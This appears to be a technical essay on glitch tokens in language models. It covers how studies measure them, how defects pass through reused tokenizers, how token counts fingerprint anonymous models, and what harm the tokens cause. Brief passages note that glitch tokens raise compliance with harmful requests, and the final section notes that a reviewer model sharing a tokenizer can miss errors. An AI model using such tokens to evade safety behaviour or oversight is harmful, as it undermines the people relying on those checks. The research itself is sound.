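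GlitchProber took about an hour and a half per model, compared with nearly 27 hours for testing the whole vocabulary. It still runs the model once on every token to get the activations, but saves time mainly by not generating an answer for most tokens. The comparison favours GlitchProber somewhat, because the full search ran all three tasks and GlitchProber ran only the repetition task.

The sample must also contain enough glitch tokens to train the classifier. In Llama-2, 6,425 of the 32,000 tokens failed the repetition prompt, so a 10% sample contains about 640. Under Land and Bartolo's stricter test, a 10% sample of OLMo's vocabulary would contain about 19, which is very few.

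### Why the reported rates disagree

Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary as under-trained, while Tang and colleagues labelled 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's and 19.50% of Mistral-7B's as glitch tokens. They tested different models, but the rates differ almost as much within a single model. For Llama-2-7b-chat, with 32,000 entries, three studies give these figures:

| Study | A token fails if | Tokens that fail | Share |
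|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | all three repetition prompts go wrong | at least 532 | at least 1.7% |
| Li and colleagues | repetition, spelling or length goes wrong | about 2,300 | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues (GlitchProber) | one repetition prompt goes wrong | 6,425 | 20% |

Oddly, one repetition prompt flagged almost three times as many tokens as a test that includes repetition and two other tasks. The most likely reason is the difference in prompts. Li and colleagues gave the model worked examples and the start of the answer, whereas GlitchProber's typical prompt is just a question asking the model to repeat the token. Many of the 6,425 failures may therefore come from how a chat model responds to that question.

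In an appendix to *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues separate the effects of the three tasks. They sorted the same results by three definitions, from which these shares of the vocabulary follow:

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

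Between 15% and 29% of the flagged tokens fail only the counting task. Dropping that task lowers the rates, but they still do not match Land and Bartolo's. Even when repetition is the only task, 7% to 10% of the vocabulary fails in each of the ten models that Tang and colleagues tested.

Neither Land and Bartolo's 2% cut-off nor their choice of which entries to exclude is the main explanation. When they tested all of OLMo's eligible tokens, only 0.4% failed. Tang and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary, including special tokens and incomplete characters, but Llama 3.1 has only 256 special tokens and 1,224 tokens with incomplete characters. Even if all of them failed, they would make up only about an eighth of the 8-billion-parameter model's 11,733 repetition failures.

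The largest remaining difference is the pass rule. Suppose a model asked to repeat "bsite" gives "website" a probability of 60% and "bsite" 30%. It writes "website", which fails an exact match. The token passes under Land and Bartolo's rule, which fails a token only if its probability is below 1% in every prompt.

The low rates therefore count only tokens that a model can hardly write at all, while the high ones count every token that it gets wrong at least once. The strict rule behind the low rates is better for finding under-trained entries. The broader set may matter to someone who needs a model to copy product codes exactly, provided the prompts resemble the real task. A glitch rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompts and the pass rule.

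### Is a token faulty if the model miscounts its letters?

According to *The "spelling miracle"*, a post on GPT-3's spelling, it is puzzling that a model can spell at all when it receives token IDs instead of letters.

Tang and colleagues defend the counting task by noting that at least 80% to 88% of each vocabulary passes it. They conclude that the failures are largely specific to certain tokens and do not simply reflect a general weakness in counting. The pass rate does show that the models can count letters, but it does not show that the tokens that fail are faulty, because longer strings may simply be harder to count.

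The tokens that fail only the counting task are the best evidence against treating miscounting as a defect. The model repeated these tokens exactly and spelled them correctly, so it can produce their letters one by one. It gets the total wrong only when it has to answer immediately. One of the twelve GlitchPatch prompts asks the model to list the characters and then give the total, which would be a better test for these tokens. There is little reason to list a token that passes this test as under-trained.

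A spelling failure is somewhat stronger evidence, because the model seems not to have learned which characters the token contains. But a model can learn a fragment's meaning well and still have trouble spelling it, as DeepSeek-V3 does with "ispiele". Repetition is the most useful of the three tasks for finding under-trained tokens. The other two mainly show how much a model has learned about a token that has already failed.

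### When only the tokenizer is public

GlitchMiner needs gradients and GlitchProber needs activations, so neither works on a closed model. For Claude 2, Anthropic had published the tokenizer but not the weights. Land and Bartolo therefore searched the vocabulary for long tokens contained in even longer ones, because the contained tokens are likely to be fragments. Limiting the search to long tokens matters because short ones such as "the" are also part of many longer tokens but occur constantly on their own.

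This search needs only the vocabulary file. In GPT-2's vocabulary it would find "GoldMagikarp" but not " SolidGoldMagikarp", the longer token that contains it, so the longer token of each pair is worth testing too. It would also miss unused single characters. Newer closed models still have trouble with long fragments. For example, GPT-4o has spelled "CHANTABILITY", the end of "MERCHANTABILITY", as "Chanceability". If an open model uses the same tokenizer as a closed model, its weights can supply more candidates.

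Testers also have less control over a closed model. Some services do not let users set the temperature or write the start of the answer, and the provider may add its own instructions. It therefore helps to ask several times and to include a model with a different tokenizer as a control. Lennart Finke did both in the tests for *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asking each OpenAI model about each token four times.

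### Reports about GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Finke's tests are also the best evidence of glitch tokens in a recent closed model. Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", and it answered with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The answer was in the wrong language but had roughly the right meaning, which suggests the model had seen the token, but too rarely to reproduce it.

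GPT-5 also recognised that a phrase advertising free adult videos was Chinese and had something to do with watching. Other Chinese spam tokens went unrecognised. The tokens that OpenAI's models identified tended to have more search results on GitHub, a code-sharing site (rank correlation 0.448). Finke cautions that this does not prove GitHub was the source, since the same phrases may be common elsewhere. But the correlation is what one would expect if the failures came from a lack of training.

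Tang and colleagues cite Finke's post, a report on GPT-6 and a report on Claude Opus 5 as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. The two reports are much weaker evidence than the post. The one on GPT-6 is a bug report titled "ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop". An under-trained token can cause a loop, but models also fall into loops without one. To attribute this loop to a token, someone would have to find a string that triggers it and show that a small change to the string prevents it.

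*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a forum post, reports that Claude Opus 5 produced strange text, such as what looked like other people's prompts, when sent the message "see the below" followed by a dash. The post suggests that the model treats the message as unfinished and continues it, as a base model would.

The blog Austin's Nerdy Things (2026) tested a variant of this in *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, sending the model short strings over 1,369 calls. The model answered a bare "---" with an average of 1,326 tokens, often a whole story or essay, and "##" with 1,849, compared with 34 for "hi". Both strings are common Markdown formatting, so the model must have seen them very often in training.

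A system prompt also made the problem disappear. Without one, Opus 5 answered "---" with a document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts. With a system prompt saying it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it did so in none of 24. Given the beginning of a file that broke off after "post", it completed the word as "post_id" or "post_title". The model was evidently mistaking the message for an unfinished document, and a rare token was not the cause.

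The same author recorded one real repetition loop in Opus 5. The model drafted a good reply, then wrote "Done." 27 times and "Final." 23 times before it finally gave the answer. Other users have described loops in earlier models:

- In *"are" you chewing my tokens?* (2026), a user of the programming tool Cursor reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 1,000 tokens of "are" during a long reasoning session. Cursor's staff replied that this was a known problem and that they had seen it in other models. "Are" is one of the most common words in English, so a lack of training cannot be the cause.
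- In *Workspace Agent stuck in a loop*, a ChatGPT user describes an agent running on GPT-5.5 that sometimes sends the same response again and again, whatever the user writes next. The problem is not tied to any particular prompt and stops when the user resets the conversation.

Of these reports, only Finke's points to under-trained tokens.

### Fixed lists become outdated

Some tools test for glitch tokens with a ready-made list. The open-source program garak, which scans language models for weaknesses, has one probe that uses its full list and a faster one that uses 100 tokens. According to its documentation, models using the same tokenizer are unlikely to be able to repeat the tokens on the list. That is too strong as a general rule, since GPT2-xl repeated half of Rumbelow and Watkins's anomalous tokens.

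A list of glitch tokens from one tokenizer may not work on a model that uses another. The new tokenizer may split each string into short, common tokens that the model repeats easily, as GPT-4 Turbo did with the Chinese spam phrases from GPT-4o's vocabulary. The model can then get a perfect score while its own glitch tokens go untested.

Such a list first has to be filtered by running each string through the target model's tokenizer and keeping only those that come out as a single token. If only 3 of 100 strings remain, the scan tests 3 tokens and gives almost no information about the rest of the vocabulary. The list then needs new candidates from the model's own tokenizer.

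## Finding out which defects came with a reused tokenizer

Two models that share a tokenizer also share its fragments, usernames and leftover code, but they may fail on different ones. So it helps to ask where an entry came from separately from why a particular model fails on it.

### The main lines of reuse

Four tokenizers lie behind many of the models in the glitch-token literature:

| Tokenizer | Entries | Models that use it with small changes or none | Models that extend it |
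|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | 50,257 | GPT-3, GPT-J, Phi-2 | |
| GPT-NeoX's | about 50,280 | Pythia, OLMo | |
| OpenAI's cl100k | about 100,000 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, StableLM2 | Qwen1.5 (151,646 entries), Llama 3 (128,256) |
| OpenAI's o200k | about 200,000 | GPT-4o, o1, o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 | gpt-oss (201,088) |

Vocabulary size doesn't reliably show whether a model reuses another model's tokenizer. GPT-NeoX's developers built a vocabulary the same size as GPT-2's from different text. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's entries, although their embedding tables have slightly more rows. Comparing the vocabulary files is safer. If one developer copied the other's tokenizer, long runs of IDs stand for the same strings in both files, and any additions usually come after them.

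Some of these tokenizer lines continue in newer models. Llama 3.1 has the same 128,256 entries as Llama 3. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 have 248,320, far more than Qwen1.5, but the count alone isn't enough to tell how much of cl100k remains in them. OpenAI's closed models are easier to trace because its open-weight gpt-oss models use the same o200k entries. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names GPT-4o and o4-mini among the models on o200k, and *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* adds o1, o3 and GPT-5. Anyone can therefore download the gpt-oss embedding table, which has a row for every ordinary entry in those closed models.

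### One vocabulary, different failures

The number of tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed as under-trained differs widely between models that use the same tokenizer:

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 0.13% |
| | Phi-2 | 103 | 0.20% |
| | GPT-J 6B | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 0.02% |
| | Pythia 6.7B | 14 | 0.03% |
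| | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 0.35% |
| cl100k | StableLM2 12B | 138 | 0.14% |
| cl100k, extended | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 0.43% |
| | Qwen1.5 32B | 2,450 | 1.62% |

(OLMo's count is 175 or 178, depending on which score selects the candidates.)

A model's training text largely determines which of the potential defects in a reused tokenizer become actual ones. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is in the vocabularies of GPT-2, GPT-J and Phi-2, but Land and Bartolo confirmed it as a defect only in GPT-J and Phi-2, which were trained on different text from GPT-2.

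By contrast, "FFIRMED" fails in GPT-NeoX and Pythia, which were trained on the text used to build the tokenizer, and also in OLMo, which was not. It is a word fragment that rarely stands alone in any text. A token that fails in every model that uses the tokenizer is therefore probably a fragment or an encoding leftover. If it fails in only some of them, their training text is the first thing to suspect.

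The counts are inexact. GPT-2 is the only model in the table that ties its embeddings, so the scan used a different score to pick GPT-2's candidates. The confirmation test is also strict, so a token missing from the confirmed list may still cause trouble.

### Same tokenizer, different size

Several developers have released a small and a large model with the same vocabulary. The last two rows count tokens that fail at least one of Tang and colleagues' three tasks (repeating, spelling and counting), so they can't be compared with the other rows.

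| Models | Failures in the smaller model | Failures in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium and XL | 49 | 67 |
| Llama 2 7B and 70B | 20 | 32 |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 556 | 462 |
| Gemma 2B and 7B | 3,161 | 800 |
| Command R (35B) and R+ (104B) | 306 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (three tasks) | 22,026 | 15,878 |
| Gemma 4 E4B and 31B (three tasks) | 48,287 | 36,045 |

The larger model fails less often in five of the seven pairs. The tokenizer cannot explain the difference, since both models in a pair use the same one. A larger model may learn more from a few examples, or its developer may have trained it on more text, and neither study separates these explanations. In the two exceptions, the GPT-2 and Llama 2 pairs, the models differ by only 18 and 12 tokens.

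When a large model takes a lot of compute to test, a small one can therefore be tested instead, but many of the small model's failures will not appear in the large one. At most 800 of the 3,161 tokens confirmed in Gemma 2B were also confirmed in Gemma 7B.

A new version of a model may have almost as many failures as the previous one. Qwen3.6-27B had 31,040 failures, and Qwen3.8-27B, which has the same tokenizer and size, had 29,451, about 5% fewer.

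### Measuring the overlap

Similar counts do not show that the same tokens fail. To find out, one has to compare the lists:

1. Choose a second model with the same tokenizer but different training text. Give both models the same tokens, with the same prompts and the same pass rule.
2. Count the tokens that fail in both, and compare the number with what chance would produce.
3. Give the shared failures to a third model with an unrelated tokenizer, after checking that this tokenizer splits each string into several tokens.
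4. Look up the IDs. Entries after the end of the borrowed vocabulary are the work of whoever extended it.

If the two models share $N$ entries, and one fails on $a$ of them and the other on $b$, unrelated failures would overlap on average in

$$E = \frac{a\,b}{N}$$

tokens. Suppose a company wants to use model B, whose developer borrowed a vocabulary of 100,000 entries and added 28,000. Model A uses the original vocabulary unchanged. B fails on 500 tokens, 380 of them borrowed and 120 added. A fails on 140 tokens, and 90 of those are among B's 380.

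By chance, the lists would share $380 \times 140 / 100{,}000 \approx 0.5$ tokens. That estimate is too low, because BPE puts rare strings late in the vocabulary, and strings that are rare in one training text are usually rare in others. If all the failures are among the last 30,000 borrowed entries, $N$ should be 30,000, and the expected overlap rises to 1.8 tokens. The actual overlap of 90 is still about 50 times as large.

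The company then gives the 90 strings to model C, which has an unrelated tokenizer. C repeats 84 and fails on 6. The 500 failures now divide as follows:

| Failures of model B | Number | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Added entries | 120 | The developer of B added them |
| Borrowed entries that fail in A but not in C | 84 | The entry came with the tokenizer and is weak in both models that use it |
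| Borrowed entries that fail in A and C | 6 | The string is difficult whatever the tokenizer |
| Borrowed entries that work in A | 290 | The entry came with the tokenizer, but B's training probably made it a defect |

Of the 500 bad entries, 380 came with the tokenizer, but only 84 of those are clearly defects that the two models share because of it. The 290 would look quite different if the company had judged B's developer by the total.

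Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 tokens in GPT-NeoX and 14 in Pythia, out of about 50,000 entries, so chance would give an overlap of about 0.003 tokens. At least three of their published examples are in both lists: "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav". The two models therefore have related defects, but both learned from the Pile, so the overlap does not show whether the tokenizer or the training text is responsible. The comparison with OLMo is more useful for separating these causes, although "FFIRMED" is the only shared example that Land and Bartolo print.

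### Entries that the borrower added or broke

The 28,000 tokens added in Llama 3 include under-trained ones such as "krvldkf". Rakuten's Japanese additions to Mistral's vocabulary include "稲田大学", a piece of "早稲田大学" (Waseda University). Land and Bartolo found that the number of under-trained tokens among Rakuten's additions was proportional to the number of tokens added. The overall rates are consistent with this, with 0.17% of entries confirmed as under-trained in Mistral 7B and 0.14% in Rakuten's model.

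Rakuten's model also fails on entries that it shares with Mistral, such as " febbra" and a Unicode private-use character. These defects may have come with the weights as well as the vocabulary, because Rakuten continued training Mistral's model instead of starting from scratch. A developer who reuses the weights inherits any embedding rows that the original developer under-trained, while one who reuses only the tokenizer starts with random rows and can still train them.

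A developer who reuses a tokenizer can also introduce defects that the original didn't have. Stability AI reused cl100k for StableLM2 but changed it to split numbers into single digits. The entries for longer numbers stayed in the vocabulary, although the tokenizer could no longer produce them and the model never saw them in training. GPT-4 has the same entries, so a comparison with it would make the defect look inherited, even though Stability AI's change caused it.

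Software changes can have a similar effect. In OLMo's tokenizer, Land and Bartolo found over 200 unreachable entries for combinations of spaces and line breaks, many of which the model had seen in training. They traced the problem partly to an incompatible change in version 0.14 of the tokenizers library. When a failure involves an unreachable entry, the library version is therefore worth checking as well as the vocabulary file.

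### Predicting failures in closed models

Outsiders cannot scan GPT-4's embeddings, but Qwen, Llama 3 and StableLM2 have embeddings for the same cl100k entries. Land and Bartolo prompted OpenAI's models with tokens from these open models and found that every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. Some wrote a different string and could not tell it from the original, and others repeated themselves.

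Two people had already found some of these tokens by hand. Adam Yedidia searched cl100k entries 98,000 to 99,999 for *SmartyHeaderCode* (2023) and found three that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could hardly repeat: "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and " davidjl". Martin Fell then searched entries 70,000 to 97,999 for *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 "Unspeakable" Glitch Tokens* (2023). One script prompted ChatGPT to repeat 200 tokens at a time, each on its own line, and another listed the tokens missing from the answer. Fell retested these one at a time and found 49 that ChatGPT struggled to repeat, not counting most word endings.

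Several of Fell's tokens are also among the examples that Land and Bartolo give for open models:

| Token | ID in cl100k | Open models where Land and Bartolo confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| " ForCanBeConverted" | 80369 | Qwen1.5 72B, StableLM2 12B, Llama 3 8B |
| " ForCanBeConvertedToF" | 80370 | Qwen1.5 32B |
| "$PostalCodesNL" | 85071 | Qwen1.5 32B, Llama 3 70B |
| "useRalative" | 89472 | Qwen1.5 72B |
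| " typingsJapgolly" | 72740 | Qwen1.5 72B |
| " StreamLazy" | 73018 | StableLM2 12B |

Land and Bartolo chose a few examples per model, so a model missing from a row may fail on that token too. The match is good evidence of inheritance because the two searches used different models and different methods. But Land and Bartolo cite Fell's search, so the match was not a blind prediction. The match also doesn't show how many of the 49 tokens a scan of an open model would have found.

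Some bad tokens, such as " ForCanBeConverted", " ForCanBeConvertedToF" and " ForCanBeConvertedToForeach", come in threes with consecutive IDs, and Fell could not explain why. They are probably successive merges, like " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" in GPT-2.

Land and Bartolo also used failures to infer which models closed models came from. Mistral's closed "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This agreed with a leaked early version of the model, which appeared to derive from Llama 2 70B. Mistral's "large" model failed on tokens typical of the company's own open models. It also sometimes wrote control tokens that Mistral later confirmed were part of the tokenizer of its open 8x22B model.

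Predictions based on an old tokenizer fail when a new model uses a different one. Land and Bartolo picked long fragments from Claude 2's vocabulary, such as "CandidateFaciNum", which is part of "iCandidateFaciNum". Some of these caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models. According to Anthropic's software notes, the Claude 2 tokenizer is not accurate for Claude 3.

### From gpt-oss to GPT-5

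Finke chose the Chinese spam phrases for testing GPT-5 in the same way, from the embedding table of gpt-oss. The translation test, which gave each model four attempts per phrase, is also a small real example of the overlap method. Of the 49 phrases with published results, GPT-5 failed all four attempts on 19, and gpt-oss-120b failed all four on 26. Both models failed on 15 of the same phrases, whereas chance would give $19 \times 26 / 49 \approx 10$. The overlap is only moderately above chance because all 49 phrases were suspects to begin with. Measured against the whole vocabulary, the same 15 would be much further above chance.

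GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b don't always fail on the same phrases. GPT-5 always translated "北京赛车女郎" (Beijing racing girls) correctly, while gpt-oss-120b never did. On "大香线蕉", a garbled phrase that includes the characters for "banana", gpt-oss-120b was right at least twice and GPT-5 never was. A scan of gpt-oss can suggest tokens to try on GPT-5, but each one needs to be tested there.

The model card also shows that gpt-oss has separate input and output embedding tables, which removes one doubt about reading its short rows as unseen tokens. OpenAI lists 1.16 billion parameters for the input and output embeddings together, about twice the 579 million in a single table with 201,088 rows of 2,880 numbers. This reading still relies on an assumption about how OpenAI applied weight decay.

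### Identifying a model by its vocabulary

Before using an open relative's list, a tester must know which tokenizer the closed model has. Asking the model to identify itself is unreliable. Świstak (2026) tried this with a range of models in *Co jest po drugiej stronie, czyli jak rozpoznawać LLM-y?* (on how to recognise language models). Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B said it was Claude, and Meituan's LongCat 2.0 said it was Gemini. Companies also often release models for testing without naming the developer, and Świstak recalls that such models usually gave the alias they were published under.

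Token counts are harder to disguise. Many services report how many tokens each request used, including those in hidden instructions that the provider adds. If a request with "Hello" uses 2,014 tokens and one with "Hello elephant" uses 2,018, then " elephant" takes four tokens, because the hidden instructions add the same number to both totals. The tester can run the same strings through public tokenizers and see which ones give the same counts.

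*Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026) applies this to an anonymous model that appeared on the model marketplace OpenRouter in February 2026. These are five of its 17 test strings:

| String | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The digits 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| An end-of-text marker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| A marker that opens a chat turn, plus "system" | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
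| Two control markers used by GLM models | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Three animal emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

Control markers are especially useful for telling tokenizers apart, because a tokenizer encodes a marker as one token if it has that marker as a special token and otherwise splits it into several.

The tokenizer of GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched on 16 of the 17 strings. Qwen2.5 matched on 11, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 on 10 each. Six strings, such as "Hello, world!", take the same number of tokens in all four tokenizers, so they cannot distinguish them. The difference is much clearer on the other 11, where GLM-4 matched 10, Qwen2.5 matched 5, and the other two matched 4 each. GLM-4 differed only on the emoji, and the post suggests that Zhipu had slightly updated its tokenizer.

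The post concluded that Pony Alpha was probably the forthcoming GLM-5, and Hugging Face's *GLM-5* recounts the Pony Alpha story as background to that model's release. Later in 2026, Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5, released another anonymous model, Ox Alpha. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* reports that Zhipu confirmed it was a GLM model after researchers had fingerprinted it. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* identifies it as GLM-5.3-Flash.

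Token counts can identify a tokenizer family but cannot distinguish two models in the same family. *Identifying Pony Alpha* could point to GLM-5 only because people expected Zhipu to release it that month. Świstak also treats each such test as a hint that needs support from other hints.

Models' reactions to glitch tokens can provide more information than the counts. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* matched several instruction-following GPT-3 models with the base models they came from, because each pair failed in similar ways. For example, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* reports that code-davinci-002 often wrote both "distribute" and "disperse" in place of " SolidGoldMagikarp", while related models each settled on one of the two. These models share a vocabulary, so the similarities must come from their weights.

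The same subtraction can show whether a suspect is still in a closed model's vocabulary. If adding " ForCanBeConverted" to a prompt raises the token count by one, the model receives it as a single token. An increase of four means the model has a different vocabulary and the suspect no longer applies.

### The same bad entry without copying

The same bad entry can appear in two vocabularies even when neither was copied from the other. A clear example is " davidjl", a glitch token in both GPT-2's vocabulary and cl100k. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* describes how GPT-4 read it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

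Willison lists the ID of " davidjl" as 23282 and presumes that the token dates from GPT-2. But Yedidia found it among the cl100k entries from 98,000 to 99,999, so the lower ID seems to belong to the older vocabulary. If OpenAI had made cl100k by extending GPT-2's vocabulary, the token would have kept its old ID.

Cl100k splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into five ordinary tokens, which suggests that OpenAI didn't build it from the same text as GPT-2's vocabulary. Running BPE for longer on the same text keeps all the earlier entries and adds new ones. Cl100k has about twice as many entries as GPT-2's vocabulary, so it should contain " SolidGoldMagikarp" if the text were the same, apart from small effects of the different rules for splitting text beforehand. The text used for cl100k still seems to have included a lot of r/counting or copies of it. According to Willison, the user davidjl123 wrote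 163,477 posts there, more than anyone else. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* attributes the missing "123" in the davidjl token to the way the tokenizer cuts up the name.

Both vocabularies may also contain strings from other games and programs. Fell's list contains " guiActive", which is the beginning of GPT-2's " guiActiveUn".

Even unrelated tokenizers commonly share entries. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), a comparison of how models and people group concepts, found that most tokenizer families overlap substantially, often by more than 60%. The paper strips markers such as the one for a leading space before comparing entries, so " token" and "token" count as the same entry, which raises the figure. Some of the overlap also comes from copying. Still, the overlap explains why the third model in the overlap method must split each string into several tokens. GPT-4, for example, would be a bad control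 for " davidjl" in GPT-2 because both have the same bad entry.

A failure that appears in several models does not always come from a shared vocabulary entry. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues report that the safety risks from glitch tokens carry over between model families and between tokenizers, and affect commercial and moderation systems. If a second model's tokenizer splits the string into common pieces, an under-trained entry in the first model's tokenizer cannot be the cause of the second model's failure.

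A possible explanation is that some strings are so unlikely that they confuse a model however the tokenizer splits them. Yedidia built such a string by repeatedly adding the token that GPT-2 rated least likely to come next, excluding known glitch tokens. GPT-2 could not repeat this string, although it could copy an equally long string of random letters. Similar attempts with GPT-4 had little success, but Yedidia could not see GPT-4's token probabilities and had to guess which tokens were unlikely.

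Tang and colleagues found that unsafe behaviour transfers between tokenizers, but a model could repeat a string perfectly and still respond to it unsafely. Their finding is therefore compatible with the evidence that repetition failures are passed on with the vocabulary. But it means that when two models with the same tokenizer fail a test, the shared failure is weak evidence of inheritance until a model with a different tokenizer has passed the same test.

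## Judging the harm, and the comparison with a shared parsing library

Few people ever ask a model to repeat a string, so failing that test matters only if it predicts trouble in real work. To find out, Tang and colleagues drew 2,000 glitch tokens at random from each of five models and used every token in three practical tasks:

- The model answers a question about something whose name contains the token. A judge model, GPT-5.6-Terra, decides whether the answer is relevant to the thing named. In a sample of 50 answers, its verdict agreed with the human one 94% of the time.
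- The model copies a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens that contains the string. The copy must match exactly, apart from spacing.
- The model completes a function in which the string is the name of a variable or of the function itself, and passes if it uses the name correctly.

| Accuracy (%) | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B | GLM-4.7-Flash | Mean | Mean with other tokens for the same string |
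|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an entity | 43.9 | 46.5 | 45.8 | 36.4 | 45.8 | 43.7 | 69.3 |
| Exact copying | 36.7 | 45.2 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 39.5 | 65.7 |
| Code completion | 52.4 | 56.3 | 54.9 | 45.6 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 68.3 |

Mean accuracy over the three tasks was 45.2%, and 70.7% of the tokens caused at least one failure. That failure rate ranged from 67.4% in Llama-3.1-70B to 74.6% in Gemma-4-E4B, so the much larger model did only slightly better.

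The failures cluster on the same tokens. The three error rates add up to 164%, so the average token failed 1.64 of the three tasks. Since 29.3% of tokens failed none, the others failed about 2.3 each. A string that a model cannot copy is therefore likely to cause errors in a question or a program too.

The study has no comparison group of ordinary words, and some of these tasks are hard without any glitch token. A model can fail on an obscure name however the tokenizer splits it. Tang and colleagues also gave the models the same strings spelled with other tokens, wherever they had found a replacement that worked, and mean accuracy rose to 67.8% (last column of the table). The text was identical, so the original tokens account for roughly 23 points of the shortfall, and probably more, because 10% to 22% of the tokens had no replacement.

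Wrong answers of this kind can be hard to notice. For the string "fortawesome", a model described a fort-building game. The string actually comes from Fort Awesome, the company behind the Font Awesome icons, and many JavaScript projects list packages whose names contain it. A developer who asks about such a package would get a fluent description of something else, without the stalling or insults that made the 2023 tokens famous.

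The damage seems to be mostly limited to the string itself. In another test, three models each read 500 sentences containing a glitch token and answered a question about the rest of each sentence. They were right 89.4% of the time, and spelling the string with other tokens changed this by only 0.1 percentage points. A finer measure did show some effect. Replacing the faulty token with other tokens reduced the error in predicting the 32 tokens after the string by an average of 3.8% over ten models.

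Some glitch tokens cause worse problems than a garbled name. Land and Bartolo found one in GPT-4o's vocabulary that appeared to make the model end its text. Glitch tokens can also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### How often people meet these strings

Most of what people type resembles a model's training text, so ordinary users seldom meet an under-trained entry. Tang and colleagues counted how often glitch tokens occurred in the 3,164 questions of four standard tests. Because each of their ten models has its own list of glitch tokens, there are 31,640 question-model pairs.

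| Test | Content | Pairs with a glitch token | Accuracy on such pairs | Accuracy on the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Hard multiple-choice questions | 2.7% | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1.4% | 75.4% | 81.3% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.6% | 73.5% | 84.7% |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 7.6% | 69.3% | 60.1% |

(The accuracy on pairs with a glitch token covers the 489 of 595 pairs for which a replacement was available. The last column averages the ten models' scores.)

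Glitch tokens occurred in 1.9% of the pairs overall, and four times as often in code, but they made hardly any difference to the results. The models answered 66.1% of the 489 questions correctly, compared with the 66.4% expected from their overall scores on each test. This comparison is rough, because models with many glitch tokens contribute more of the 489 pairs. A more direct check, replacing the tokens, also showed little effect. It turned five wrong answers into right ones, about one in 6,300 (5 in 31,640), and two right answers into wrong ones.

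These results are compatible with the 70.7% failure rate. A chemistry question may include a glitch token in a name that doesn't affect the answer, whereas in the practical tasks the answer depended on the string. Glitch tokens are also defined so broadly that many of the tokens on these lists fail only when the model has to count letters.

An average over all users can therefore hide a serious problem for a few of them, because a product code, database field or identifier appears in the same form every time. If 60 of a shop's 40,000 product names contain a glitch token, only 0.15% of the catalogue is affected, but the shop's assistant would keep giving wrong answers about those products, and rewording the question would often not help.

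A glitch token can reach a model without the user typing it. Land and Bartolo point out that models increasingly retrieve data from outside sources and use tools, which exposes them to text nobody has checked. A programming agent may come across a glitch token in a log file or a list of packages. If it then passes a misread name to a search engine or a program, the error spreads to steps that would otherwise have worked.

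Anyone with a list of a model's glitch tokens can measure their own exposure by running the tokenizer over a sample of real documents and counting how often IDs from the list occur. Searching the text for the strings gives the wrong count, since a search for "rastructure" would also find the normal token "Infrastructure". It also matters where the tokens occur, because a faulty token in a page footer is usually harmless, while one in a part number that the model has to copy into an order needs attention.

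### When models check one another

Developers often have one model review another's work, and the review is most useful when the two models make different mistakes. Two models with the same tokenizer receive a suspect string as the same single ID. If both developers trained on little text containing that string, the reviewer may be unable to detect the first model's error.

Suppose a model misreads 100 of 10,000 names, and a second model reviews its output. If the second model misreads 1% of names, independently of the first, it would misread about one of those 100 and be unable to check it. If it shares the first model's tokenizer and most of the gaps in its training text, it might be unable to check most of the 100.

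In Lennart Finke's translation test, gpt-oss-120b failed on 79% of the suspect Chinese phrases that GPT-5 never got right. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, could have caught all of these errors. But each model translated on its own, so the test measures shared failures, not how often a reviewer would approve a wrong translation. Tang and colleagues' practical tasks also give results for one model at a time.

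Other models that share a tokenizer have much less overlap in their under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX has only 10 confirmed under-trained tokens, compared with OLMo's 178, so it could be useful for reviewing OLMo's output even though they share a vocabulary. A model reviewing its own output is the worst case, because the embedding rows are identical.

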